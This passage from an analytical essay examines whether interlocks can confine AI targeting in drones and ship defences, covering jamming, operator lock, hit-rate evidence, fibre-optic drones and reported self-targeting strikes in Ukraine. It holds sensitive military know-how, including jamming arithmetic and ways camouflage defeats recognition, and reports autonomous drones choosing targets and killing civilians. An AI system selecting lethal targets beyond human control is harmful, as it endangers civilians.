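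The area and time clauses are familiar onboard interlocks. If the two officers' approvals have to arrive in flight, they form a link-dependent interlock, and a jammer can prevent firing by blocking the link. For a clause on target classes, a chip can check whether "tank" is on a list of permitted targets, but someone or something has to classify the target first. If the recognition software does that, the clause repeats the software's judgment instead of checking it.

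The worked exercise, Operation ACME VIGIL, is fictional and uses a search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. Four clauses run on the drone's chip and two on the server, and the chip blocks any manoeuvre outside its clauses whether or not the link is up. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They have not published measurements of the delay the interlock adds to each act, and their simulations of how far the wider scheme reduces harm are still running. For now, the proposal is a detailed specification with no evidence about how it would perform in combat.

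### When holding fire is dangerous

All these designs rely on a safe fallback. Bansal and colleagues formally assume that, from every permitted state, the monitor has at least one safe action that leads to another permitted state. A car can brake, an F-16 can turn away, and a nuclear bomb in storage can stay inert indefinitely.

A ship under attack has no safe default. If a missile will hit in seven seconds, an interlock that withholds fire for that long may lose the ship, but firing would be catastrophic if the object is an airliner. When either error can kill hundreds of people, blocking fire by default is a choice about who bears the risk, and the proofs of run-time assurance do not make that choice safe. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*, a 2025 review of a lower-stakes subject, gives the general condition that a fallback supports automation only if it can produce an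 acceptable alternative before the deadline.

An attack drone is an intermediate case between the bomb and the ship. Holding fire protects bystanders, but the surviving tank may kill the soldiers who launched the drone.

The best reply is that the fallback need not be silence. A ship can fall back on a fixed rule that fires. Let D stand for "the object meets a fixed description of an attack", R for "the learned component's output is *attack*", and C for the other interlock conditions. The ship's weapon then follows the rule

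fire = D or (R and C).

D might require that the crew has switched the weapon to automatic, that the object is closing at more than 300 metres a second, and that its path will pass within 100 metres of the ship. A missile heading for the ship at 700 metres a second meets the speed and path conditions, while an airliner at cruising speed is too slow. The weapon is still confined because the learned component cannot cause firing by itself, but the weapon fires even if that component misses the missile. Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships at close range, already relies on similar fixed criteria.

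D can be wrong too, because a friendly jet flying fast and straight at the ship would meet the description. The advantage is that engineers can work out in advance which objects will meet it, and commanders can keep their own aircraft off such paths.

This reply largely holds for fast attackers, because their speed and course identify them. It also applies to some slow ones. A drone approaching at 50 metres a second from 5 km away takes 100 seconds to arrive, long enough for a person to look at it. On a ship, that person's consent to fire travels by cable, which an enemy cannot jam by radio.

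The case for confinement fails when an attack is hard to identify and also leaves no time for a person to judge it, because it is fast or has too many parts. Michael's decoys and warheads are an example, if they fly alike and the defender has too few interceptors for all of them. Another is a swarm of 300 small drones with friendly drones among them. A target description broad enough to cover every attacker would also cover the friendly drones, and a narrower one would miss some attackers. Proponents of confinement have no general answer to such attacks, so someone has to accept the losses or let the learned component decide.

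### What an interlock cannot measure

An interlock can check only what it can measure or receive. It can easily check place, time, speed and a coded signal, but no simple device can detect whether a man in a treeline is a soldier or a farmer, or whether he is trying to surrender.

Wan and colleagues prove that better engineering of the check cannot remove this limit. Suppose that two situations call for opposite decisions. Let α be the probability that a check permits the attack it should block, β the probability that it blocks the attack it should permit (a false veto), and δ a measure of how far the available readings differ between the two situations, from 0 for identical to 1 for unmistakable. Then

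α + β + δ ≥ 1.

An interlock that checks only a boundary and a clock cannot distinguish a tractor from a tank in the same field, so δ is 0. To stop 99 percent of attacks on tractors, it must also stop at least 99 percent of attacks on tanks. If a crude heat sensor raised δ to 0.3, the interlock would still have to stop at least 69 percent of attacks on tanks to protect tractors equally well.

The inequality applies to neural networks too, but a network with a good camera has far more information, so its δ is higher, which is why designers use it. It also means that the judgment with the most at stake, whether this is the right kind of object, is the one they have no simple check for.

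A commander can get around this limit by setting a boundary, before the drone takes off, around a valley that scouts have found free of civilians. The interlock then doesn't need to tell a tank from a tractor, as long as the scouts are right and no civilians drive in afterwards. A coded signal can also give the interlock a person's judgment that the object is a tank, which no simple sensor can measure, but sending that signal in flight requires a communications link.

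Blycha and colleagues accept that anything their clauses omit goes unchecked. In their scheme, the commander and the legal officer must still judge whether an attack distinguishes soldiers from civilians and whether the expected harm is proportionate. If the drone will lose its link on the way, they must make those judgments before takeoff.

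## Whether jamming requires the weapon to choose its own target

An FPV drone normally depends on two radio links, one that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and one that carries the camera picture back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies so that the receiver can't pick out the real signal.

Radio power falls with the square of distance, so in open air the noise on the command link compares with the signal as

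noise ÷ signal = (J ÷ P) × (D ÷ d)²,

where J and P are the transmitting powers of the jammer and the pilot, D is the distance from the pilot to the drone, and d is the distance from the jammer to the drone. Suppose a small jammer has a hundredth of the pilot's power and the drone is 10 km from its pilot. When the drone is 2 km from the jammer, the noise is only a quarter as strong as the signal. At 200 metres it is 25 times as strong. A small jammer on a vehicle can therefore cut the link in the last seconds of an attack on that vehicle, when the pilot most needs to steer.

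CSIS reports that Russian troops use portable jammers to protect valuable equipment within roughly 200–300 metres, and larger, generator-powered ones to cover much wider areas. By late 2024, the small jammers had become common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, according to *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters report in The Christian Science Monitor.

Pilots also lose the link near the target even when nobody is jamming. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) recalls six months as a volunteer on a Ukrainian drone team. As a drone descended, obstacles between it and a pilot up to 10 km away weakened the signal. Pilots sometimes climbed, pointed the drone at the target and hoped momentum would carry it there, which made a doorway or a window hard to hit.

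### Mark, track, lose the link, continue

Operator lock puts the human decision before the point where the link usually fails. An attack goes through four stages:

1. The pilot flies the drone until the target is visible in the camera picture.
2. The pilot marks the target.
3. Tracking software finds the marked object in each new picture, and the drone steers towards it.
4. The link fails, and the drone continues to the target alone.

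The pilot gives consent at the second stage, and the drone needs no signal after that, so a jammer beside the target takes effect too late to block the attack. The 2012 American rule on lost links would have allowed this. If the link survives, the pilot can still help. On VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system that CSIS describes, the pilot can nudge the drone towards a thinly armoured part of a tank.

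Combat video that Russia intercepted from a Ukrainian drone shows the drone locking on, losing its signal and continuing to fly, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters about a 20-kilometre flight against what looked like a Russian tank: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it" (Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*).

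### What the hit rates measure

The published hit rates come from interviews, one official, one seller and one pilot's own records.

| Account | Basis | Flown by hand | With terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, main finding, March 2025 | Interviewees from several military organisations and companies | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| CSIS, same study | Interviews with frontline operators | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | – |
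| The Christian Science Monitor | A Ukrainian official speaking to Reuters in July 2024 | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | about 80%, as a prediction |
| Kyiv Independent, 2025 | The Fourth Law's founder, on preliminary results from one brigade | 20% | 80% |
| Jajcay | His own team's sorties, 2024–25 | 43% | – |

Success rates for guided drones agree better than those for manual ones, which range from 10 to 50 percent. Skill explains part of that spread, but Jajcay's records show that different ways of counting can produce nearly as wide a range within one team. He counted a sortie as a success only if the drone reached the intended target, identified it correctly, hit it and exploded, and 43 percent did. In about another 10 percent, the drone hit the target but the charge failed, so counting every hit gives about 53 percent. Including missions the team had to decline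 because of weather, faults or interference lowers the rate to between 20 and 30 percent. Most of the sorties were second strikes on targets that another weapon had already hit.

CSIS applies a loose standard of accuracy to guided drones, since its interviewees expected them to land within a "reasonable radius" of the target rather than on a specific point. A drone that meets this standard is likely to hit a tank somewhere but may not disable it.

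Jajcay's records also allow a rough estimate of how much jamming alone can explain. Enemy jammers brought down 31 percent of his team's sorties. If those drones had flown on and done as well as the rest, the strict success rate would have risen from 43 to 62 percent and the looser one from 53 to 77 percent. The 77 percent figure falls within CSIS's range of 70–80 percent for guided drones, which makes that range believable. However, success rates would have risen only about one and a half times, while CSIS reports a rise of three to four times.

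Some of the remaining gain may come from correcting pilots' errors. CSIS mentions signal delays of two to three seconds, during which a drone at 100 km/h travels 56 to 83 metres. Tired or frightened pilots also make mistakes. Novices gain most when software takes over the final approach. For skilled pilots, who achieve 30–50 percent, a rise to 70–80 percent is a 1.4- to 2.7-fold improvement.

CSIS's other figure, one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, adds little independent support because it mostly restates the difference in hit rates. A force that hits 12 percent of the time needs about eight drones per hit, and one that hits 75 percent of the time needs about 1.3.

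The jamming that makes guidance useful also makes strikes harder to confirm. Dmytro Vovchuk of NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian maker of guidance software, told Reuters that his company could not always confirm strikes visually. The company had delivered more than 10,000 units by then, and he could vouch for three destroyed tanks and many strikes on supply targets.

For a controlled comparison, researchers would start with a list of requested missions and randomly decide for each one whether the pilot may use the lock. Both groups would need the same drones and cameras, because fitting a guidance module can mean replacing an analogue camera with a digital one, and the better picture might raise the hit rate even without tracking. A second drone would film each impact, and someone who didn't know whether the pilot was allowed to use the lock would judge the footage.

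The trial could be small. If the true rates were 40 and 75 percent, 100 flights in each group would produce a difference more than five times its standard error. The Kyiv School of Economics estimates that Ukraine made 30,000–45,000 FPV attacks a month in 2025, so 200 flights would be less than 1 percent of a month's attacks.

Even a perfect trial of this kind would not settle the dispute over confinement. In the systems behind these figures, a person chose the target and the software then flew the last 100 to 1,000 metres, as Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, explained in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*. In the critics' formula, guidance raises only *h*, the share of attacks that hit. The figures are good evidence for using a learned component to steer, but they do not measure the effect of letting the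 drone choose its target. Measuring that would require a third group of drones that pick their own targets, and a count of wrong engagements in all three groups.

### How common guided drones have become

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, out of nearly 2 million that it built or ordered. That share of half a percent, which commentators still repeat, is out of date and was probably too low even then. Bondar cautioned that the real total might be much higher, and NORDA's deliveries alone would account for it. She estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025.

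Sources disagree about how fast the technology improved. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who, after almost two years of tests, called the technology "raw" in May 2025 and said it performed poorly on short-range drones. By November, Hunder reported dozens of systems in use, some installed in thousands of drones. Axe's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) dates large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. Axe thinks the technology has largely solved the jamming problem that disillusioned Jajcay.

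None of them gives a share for 2026. The Institute for the Study of War puts Ukraine's total FPV drone production in 2025 at close to 3 million.

### When there is nothing to mark

Critics of confinement can accept all of this and still argue that operator lock fails when the pilot never gets to mark a target. This can happen when jamming starts too early, the target is hidden, or the drone flies beyond the range of its link.

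Whether jamming starts too early for the pilot to choose the target depends on how far away the pilot can lock onto it. The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module guides the drone over the last 400 to 500 metres, according to The Defense Post's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. CSIS describes another Ukrainian product, ZIR, that locks on from 1 km, and Mex spoke of marking a car from 2 to 3 km. The manufacturer who called the technology raw said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets even at 500 metres.

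If a jammer has a radius of 300 metres, a lock at 500 metres leaves the pilot 200 metres to spare, or about seven seconds at 100 km/h. Wide-area jamming may leave no margin. In the summer of 2024, the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained that the Russians were placing jammers along the front line instead of near the target, which made it hard to keep a connection after launch.

VGI-9's cruise control helps with some of these early losses by holding the drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed area. If the link returns on the far side, the pilot can look for a target and mark it as usual. Holding a course doesn't require the machine to select a target, and an autopilot can do it without a learned component. The method fails if the jamming extends all the way to the target or the drone has to turn on the way.

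Machine selection has only a limited advantage against hidden targets. A pilot can't mark a tank under a net, but software using the same camera may not find it either. CSIS says AI can notice decoys and camouflage that fool people, but also lists both among the main obstacles to automatic recognition. Software has a clearer advantage when the target hides first and moves later. A drone that chooses its own target could lose its link, wait for a vehicle to leave a barn, and then attack it. Operator lock allows this only if the pilot marked that vehicle earlier.

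Flights beyond the radio link are becoming more common. Ukraine's "middle-strike" drones attack supply lorries, air defences and depots about 20 to 200 km behind the front. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in May 2026 that strikes beyond 20 km had doubled since March and quadrupled since February, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026).

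At those distances a commander can choose a fixed target, such as a depot, before takeoff. According to Janes, the state news agency Tass quoted a Russian security source in September 2026 who claimed that most Ukrainian drones attacking targets inside Russia follow pre-programmed routes, while some sent against valuable targets remain under active control.

The American company Shield AI and the Ukrainian firm Iron Belly have tested a way to choose a particular distant object as a target. In a trial watched by the Kyiv Independent, a reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car from every angle and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which had to find the car by itself. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes, but it recovered without help and reached the car. The method could extend operator lock to 100 km or more if the target is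 still where the first drone saw it.

Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* reports the Ukrainian defence ministry's description of its middle-strike drones. An operator flies the drone to a designated square on the map. The onboard software then takes over, searches for military equipment and puts a tracking marker on a target when it recognises one.

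If nobody confirms that marker, the drone selects its own target inside a boundary that a person chose. The ministry does not mention confirmation in its description. According to Hunder's November 2025 report, Ukraine's stated position was that a human must make any decision to strike. The description is consistent with that position only if an operator still approves the marked target over a working link, or if officials regard choosing the square as the decision. Under the Pentagon's definitions, choosing a square would not count as selecting the target.

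How often operators lose the chance to mark a target is unknown. Jajcay's 31 percent covers all losses to enemy jamming, whether or not the pilot had seen the target. His lower success rate of 20–30 percent, which counts declined sorties, implies that the team declined between 43 and 115 sorties for every 100 it flew. Some of those would have met jamming from the start, but others were declined because of bad weather or broken drones, and he does not give separate figures. A unit could find out by recording, for each lost drone, whether the target was on the screen when the link failed.

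### After the last human check

Operator lock leaves the choice of target with a person, but it is a doubtful case of confinement because the learned component steers a live warhead after the last human check. In a confined weapon, the pilot's consent is one of the conditions for firing. The pilot satisfies that condition by marking a vehicle, and it stays satisfied while the tracker estimates which part of each new image shows that vehicle. The tracker cannot start an attack alone, but an error in its tracking during the attack can change what the warhead hits.

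Russia's Lancet, a fixed-wing attack drone, reportedly had this problem. The Institute for the Study of War describes combat footage from late January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locks onto an armoured vehicle, then turns away at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. The footage doesn't show why the drone turned, and Western analysts doubted at the time how much of the Lancet's flight was automated. According to Breaking Defense, Russia introduced the feature and then apparently abandoned it.

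One video is not enough to estimate an error rate, and the usual hit statistics don't separate such errors from other misses. They count a drone that strikes a bus the same way as one that falls into an empty field. At CSIS's rates, 20 to 30 of every 100 guided drones fail to hit the target, and the study does not break down where they end up.

Better trackers prevent some errors but can introduce others. A basic tracker follows a patch of pixels, so it can lose a vehicle that drives into shadow. Azhnyuk, The Fourth Law's founder, told the Kyiv Independent that his company's software recognises the target itself and can keep tracking it through shadows and treelines. Software that recognises vehicles can also correct the pilot's aim. Mex said that his system had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and that if he placed his mark from 2 or 3 km away, it would adjust to the car.

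That correction is useful when there is only one car. But at 2 km, an aiming error of half a degree puts the mark about 17 metres from where the pilot meant it to go. In a line of traffic, the mark may then be nearer to a different vehicle, and the software chooses the target because the pilot has marked only a place. Over long distances, operator lock can therefore become machine selection even if the rules stay the same.

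The enemy can also try to cause errors. Euromaidan Press reports that Russian troops paint vehicles with zebra-like stripes to confuse software trained on normal shapes and camouflage. If the stripes make a drone lose its lock on a vehicle, the best result for bystanders is for the drone to abort the attack.

### Limits that could catch a wrong turn

An onboard interlock can catch some of these errors by comparing the tracker's aim point with the place the pilot marked. The target can have moved only so far since then. A fixed rule could therefore disable the warhead if the aim point leaves a circle of radius

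*r* = *v* × *t*,

where *v* is the target's highest plausible speed and *t* is the time since the lock. For a parked howitzer, *v* is zero, and the circle only has to allow for measurement errors of, say, 20 metres. A vehicle that might drive off at 80 km/h needs far more room. A drone that locks on from 500 metres takes 18 seconds to arrive, so the circle grows to 400 metres. From 1 km it grows to 800 metres and covers four times the area. The longer lock ranges that help against jamming make this interlock weaker.

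Another rule could guard against sudden jumps in the aim point. At 80 km/h and 30 pictures a second, a vehicle moves about 0.7 metres between pictures. If the aim point moves ten metres in that time, the tracker has almost certainly switched to something else, and the interlock can block the warhead even when the new object is inside the circle. This rule would not detect a gradual switch, such as when two lorries pass each other and the tracker follows the wrong one.

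Both rules need distances in metres, which a cheap drone has to estimate from its camera and its own motion. Errors in that estimate belong in Γ, the probability that the true state lies outside the range the monitor assumes. If the monitor gets its estimate from the tracker, one fault can make both the tracker and the monitor fail. Tighter limits also cause more false vetoes, for example when a gust of wind shakes the camera. An interlock that acts in the last second disables the warhead, but the drone still hits something at 100 km/h.

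A timer is easier to build and check. It can end the lock shortly after the drone should have arrived, so a drone that has lost its target cannot keep looking for another.

Fielded drones already have at least one fixed safeguard. VGI-9's targeting function stays off unless someone enters a PIN before each mission. This prevents an enemy who captures the drone from using the function, but it doesn't prevent the tracker from following the wrong vehicle. CSIS's accounts of VGI-9, ZIR and The Fourth Law's module mention no interlock that compares the aim point with the original mark. For longer-range drones, the Kyiv School of Economics lists a live link for cancelling a mission or changing its target as a promising development. A person could use it to correct an error, but only while the link works.

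### Keeping the link with a cable

Radio jamming does not affect fibre-optic drones, because the pilot's commands and the camera picture travel through a thin glass fibre that unwinds behind the drone. The pilot sees the target until impact and can divert the drone if the target turns out to be a civilian bus. An interlock that depends on the link to the pilot therefore still works under jamming, and no learned component has to steer the drone.

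Both armies turned to fibre-optic drones in 2024 and early 2025, while machine vision was still unreliable, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Russia did so first. The Atlantic Council says these drones helped make Ukraine's position in Russia's Kursk region unsustainable before its withdrawal in March 2025, and contributed to Ukraine losing 25 percent more vehicles there than Russia. Other forces also fought in Kursk, so these outcomes don't show how much difference the cable made.

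Cables also have drawbacks. Jajcay did not fly fibre-optic drones himself, but other pilots told him they are hard to handle. An obstacle can snag the fibre, and a drone that circles or doubles back can tangle it. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reports that the spool weighs more than a kilogram, that most units work at 15 to 25 km, and that soldiers complain of faulty batches. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) gives 50 km as the longest cable on record. Each drone still needs a pilot, so cables don't solve a shortage of pilots.

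The price of fibre then rose from about $4–5 per kilometre to $20 and sometimes $30 in early 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones*. The Kyiv Independent reports a larger increase for a finished 50-kilometre spool, from around $300 to $2,500. The rise is partly due to the war itself, in which the two armies use an estimated 50–60 million km of fibre a year, according to Kyiv Post's *Price of Chinese Fiber-Optic Cable Doubles as Russia Doubles Down on Drones*. AI data centres also compete for the same bend-resistant fibre (DroneXL, 2026).

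Fibre costs $20–30 per kilometre, so 20 km costs $400–600. A complete radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350, and The Fourth Law's guidance module costs about $70. Operator lock is therefore now the cheaper option than fibre wherever the pilot can see the target in time.

The share of drones that use a cable in 2026 is uncertain:

- In January, a Ukrainian military analyst told Ukrainska Pravda that they made up no more than 15 percent of all drones along the front.
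- In April, StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026) gave 32 percent for Ukraine and 24 percent for Russia, without naming a source.
- In May, a Ukrainian operator told DroneXL that use had declined, which the outlet put down to price.
- In September, Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that cable drones made up 70 percent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth.

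The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, and a percentage of all drones also counts reconnaissance aircraft and bombers that rarely need a cable. Those differences may explain much of the gap between 15 and 70 percent. StrategyPage's comparison is harder to accept, because the Kyiv Independent describes Ukraine as far less reliant on cables than Russia. Supply has also grown, and Ukraine delivered 92 percent of the previous year's total of fiber-optic drones in under four months, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front*. Cable drones are more than a niche product, but no single percentage for the whole front is reliable.

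A satellite link can reach a drone over a highway 150 km behind the front, which is too far for a fibre-optic cable. Militarnyi reports that a terminal for Starlink, the American satellite internet network, now costs less than a coil of fibre. Rob Lee, who studies the Russian military at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told the Kyiv Independent that Starlink is almost impossible to jam. Ukraine can use it, while Russia has lost nearly all access and has no comparable network. A Ukrainian operator may therefore be able to approve an attack on a moving lorry at a distance where a Russian operator has no link, so Russia has a stronger reason than Ukraine to let a drone choose its own target.

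## What has happened when drones chose their own targets

Russia appears to have let a drone choose its own target in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. On July 6, 2026, a small Russian attack drone called a Molniya flew towards a petrol station, hit a nearby building and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

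Seven weeks later the New York Times published an investigation by Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. The Ukrainian officers and drone experts he interviewed think people programmed the drone before launch to fly to one particular petrol station, navigating by comparing camera pictures with stored images of the ground. Near the station, recognition software was to pick the exact object to attack, most likely a propane tank. The drone never reached a tank because it failed to steer around the building.

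### The evidence from the wreckage

A Ukrainian forensic team examined debris from this strike and from others in the city. Air defence commanders and drone experts also contributed to the findings, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out point by point:

- The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals.
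- The drones contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer for robotics and machine vision that costs a few hundred dollars. The American chipmaker Nvidia makes it.
- The computer in the fatal drone was not encrypted. Investigators could see the stored terrain images and read code that showed which kinds of object the software had learned to attack.

The first two findings suggest that nobody was steering the drone, but they would also fit a drone flying to programmed coordinates. The computer is powerful enough to recognise targets, but it could have been used only for navigation. The claim that the drone was choosing its own target therefore depends mainly on the code, which only Ukrainian officials and experts have described.

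Outside sources have confirmed only part of this account. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones that had stayed largely intact, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed Jetson Orins. Meduza points out that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed three people. Russia had not publicly acknowledged the strike when Gizmodo published *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

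The account is still credible, partly because Ukrainians described these drones before anyone had died. Zakharchenko (2026), in *Kremlin Employing AI-Controlled Attack, Recce Drones Over Zaporizhzhia*, reported on July 3 that Russia had begun using an autonomous Molniya in large numbers in the region, and that ordinary drone detectors might give no early warning of it. Many detectors detect drones by their radio signals, and these drones sent none. Ukraine says the tests in Zaporizhzhia began in May.

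### What an interlock could have changed

None of these accounts describes a recognition error. People chose the petrol station, and local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia has repeatedly aimed its test drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. An interlock that checked the class of target against a permitted list would have allowed the attack, because the side that trained the software to find propane tanks would also have written the list.

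A protected-area rule would have been more useful. The drone could have carried a map of places where its warhead must stay unarmed, such as petrol stations, hospitals and homes, and checked its position against the map without a radio link. But the attacker has to load the map. Confinement limits what software can do against the attacker's wishes, and it doesn't protect anyone from the attacker.

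The immediate cause of the deaths was bad steering. An interlock that kept the charge unarmed until the last few metres might have prevented it from exploding in the crash and saved all three victims. It would not have stopped the next drone, which might have avoided the building and hit a tank full of propane.

The strike is also weak evidence for the critics of confinement, whose best example is the howitzer that nobody had seen before the link failed. Propane tanks do not move, so someone could have marked one on a satellite picture before takeoff. Recognition probably served to correct navigation errors. If terrain matching leaves a drone 30 metres off course, it can still find the station but will miss a tank unless its software can recognise one.

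### Russia's route to the autonomous Molniya

Three months before the strike, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) described a much simpler Molniya. Volunteers built the first ones in garage workshops from foam and plywood for a reported $300 each, and the state then paid for mass production. An operator locked the drone onto a target, and basic machine vision followed a moving object that stood out from its background, without recognising what the object was.

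A drone that looks for propane tanks needs much more capable software but can use the same cheap airframe. The extra computer may double the price of the most basic model, but the total is still around $500 to $1,000, compared with the $50,000 that analysts commonly estimate for a Lancet. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets. If it put recognition computers in a tenth of the Molniyas at that rate, it would fly about 220 self-targeting drones a month.

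The recognition computer had appeared earlier in another Russian drone, the V2U, which carries a warhead of up to 3 kg for 40 to 60 km. Bondar concludes that with the V2U Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. Her best evidence is that V2Us Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile network modems, while those from October and November had no modem or other external link. They reportedly ran YOLOv5, a widely available neural network that finds objects in pictures.

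Six or seven V2Us can fly together without apparent radio contact. Their wings have distinctive markings, and Bondar suggests that each drone may use its camera to recognise the others by these markings. She says this explanation fits the observed behaviour but is unconfirmed.

According to the most worrying report about the V2U, from May 2025, seven of the drones left their planned mission after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled above it and then attacked together. If the report is accurate, the drones chose their own target, with terrible results, and a boundary around the planned target could have prevented the attack if the gathering lay outside it. However, V2Us still contained modems in the following two months, so an operator may have redirected the group.

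That uncertainty may also explain why two of Bondar's statements seem to conflict. She wrote in April 2026 that Russia kept developing the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties", but in August she told Kramer that the July strike would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. The statements are compatible if the earlier casualties were injuries, or if she considers the evidence of autonomy weaker in the earlier case.

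Bondar is sceptical of other Russian claims. The drone maker Zala Aero credited its Lancet with hitting a fast Ukrainian sea drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the video thought a person had steered the final approach. Another company, Kronshtadt, has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no evidence that anyone has used them in combat. The evidence about the V2U is stronger because some of it comes from captured hardware.

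According to The Insider, Ukrainian military intelligence reported on August 12 that it had found a Jetson Orin computer in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. This does not prove that the missile chooses targets, because the computer could be there to navigate by matching camera images to stored ones. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, 2026) notes that American Tomahawk missiles already used this technique in the 1980s.

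### The claim about Chasiv Yar

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, says his country's forces were the first to use drones that chose their own targets. On June 10, 2026, *New Scientist* published his account of a test near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around the middle of 2024. Ten drones switched to "Terminator mode", cut their communications and used onboard software to search for and attack targets without anyone's approval. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says two Russian soldiers reportedly died.

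AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying of the mode, "Everything it sees will be killed." He also said his company has not repeated the trial.

The Ukrainian government has not confirmed any of this, and its rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Kokhanovskyy wants those rules changed and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. He says the drones sent back no video, so somebody must have learned of the two deaths another way, perhaps from a reconnaissance drone or an intercepted radio call, but neither Small Wars Journal article identifies such a source.

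Even if the story is true, it is weak evidence of how well software can tell targets apart. A drone ordered to attack everything it finds in an area only has to detect that something is there, so protecting civilians depends entirely on the choice of area. Ten flights are also too few to establish safety. Even if none of the ten drones had attacked the wrong thing, the true error rate could still be as high as 26 percent per flight, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

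In late July 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, told the New York Times about new Ukrainian trials in Russian-occupied Crimea in which AI systems select targets independently. Meduza wrote in August that no deaths had been reported from the trials.

### What the software fails to see

The most direct account of target recognition in combat comes from an anonymous officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* in early 2026. He said that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot. The software "still misses quite a lot of stuff" even though its developers had plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields to train on, but he expected it to improve.

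Small images are one reason. Suppose a drone's camera has a 60-degree field of view and produces a picture 640 pixels wide. At 1 km the picture covers a width of about 1,150 metres, so each pixel covers 1.8 metres and a 7-metre tank is only four pixels long. At 300 metres the tank is 13 pixels long, but a person is about one pixel wide. A better camera or a zoom lens helps, but either adds to the cost of a drone that the army expects to lose.

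The enemy can make targets harder to recognise. After Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025, Russia repainted some of its aircraft and laid tyres on them, according to Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War. The aim was to make the aircraft look different from the pictures a drone had learned from. Snow can have a similar effect on software trained only on summer footage.

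Merlin Hipp, who founded the German company Lancelot Systems, was more optimistic in the same article. He said his company's model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty, and he expected the next version to match the best drone pilots. In his demonstration, the percentage shown above each vehicle reached 90 for some of the nearer ones and was lower for those in the background.

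Those percentages are the model's own confidence scores. They would measure accuracy only if the model were right in eight of every ten cases it scored at 80, and they leave out every vehicle it failed to notice. They do show the tradeoff a designer faces in setting an attack threshold. At 90 percent, a drone would ignore most of the vehicles in Hipp's pictures. A lower threshold would include more of them, but also more tractors.

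Disguised aircraft and decoys mainly cause the attacker to miss targets and waste drones. The dangerous error for bystanders is mistaking a civilian object for a military one, and the number of such errors depends heavily on where the drone is. Suppose the software flags 80 percent of the military lorries it sees and 2 percent of the civilian ones. On a road far behind the front, with 50 civilian lorries for each military one, every 51 lorries would include on average one civilian lorry and 0.8 military lorries that the software flags, so more than half of its attacks would be on civilian lorries. On a stretch of front with ten military lorries for each civilian one, about one attack in 400 would be.

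A well-chosen boundary can therefore protect civilians more than a moderately better network can. If engineers halved the false alarm rate to 1 percent, 38 percent of the attacks on the rear road would still be wrong. This weakens the case for machine selection, because a drone is likely to be out of radio range on long flights behind the front, where civilian traffic is also heaviest.

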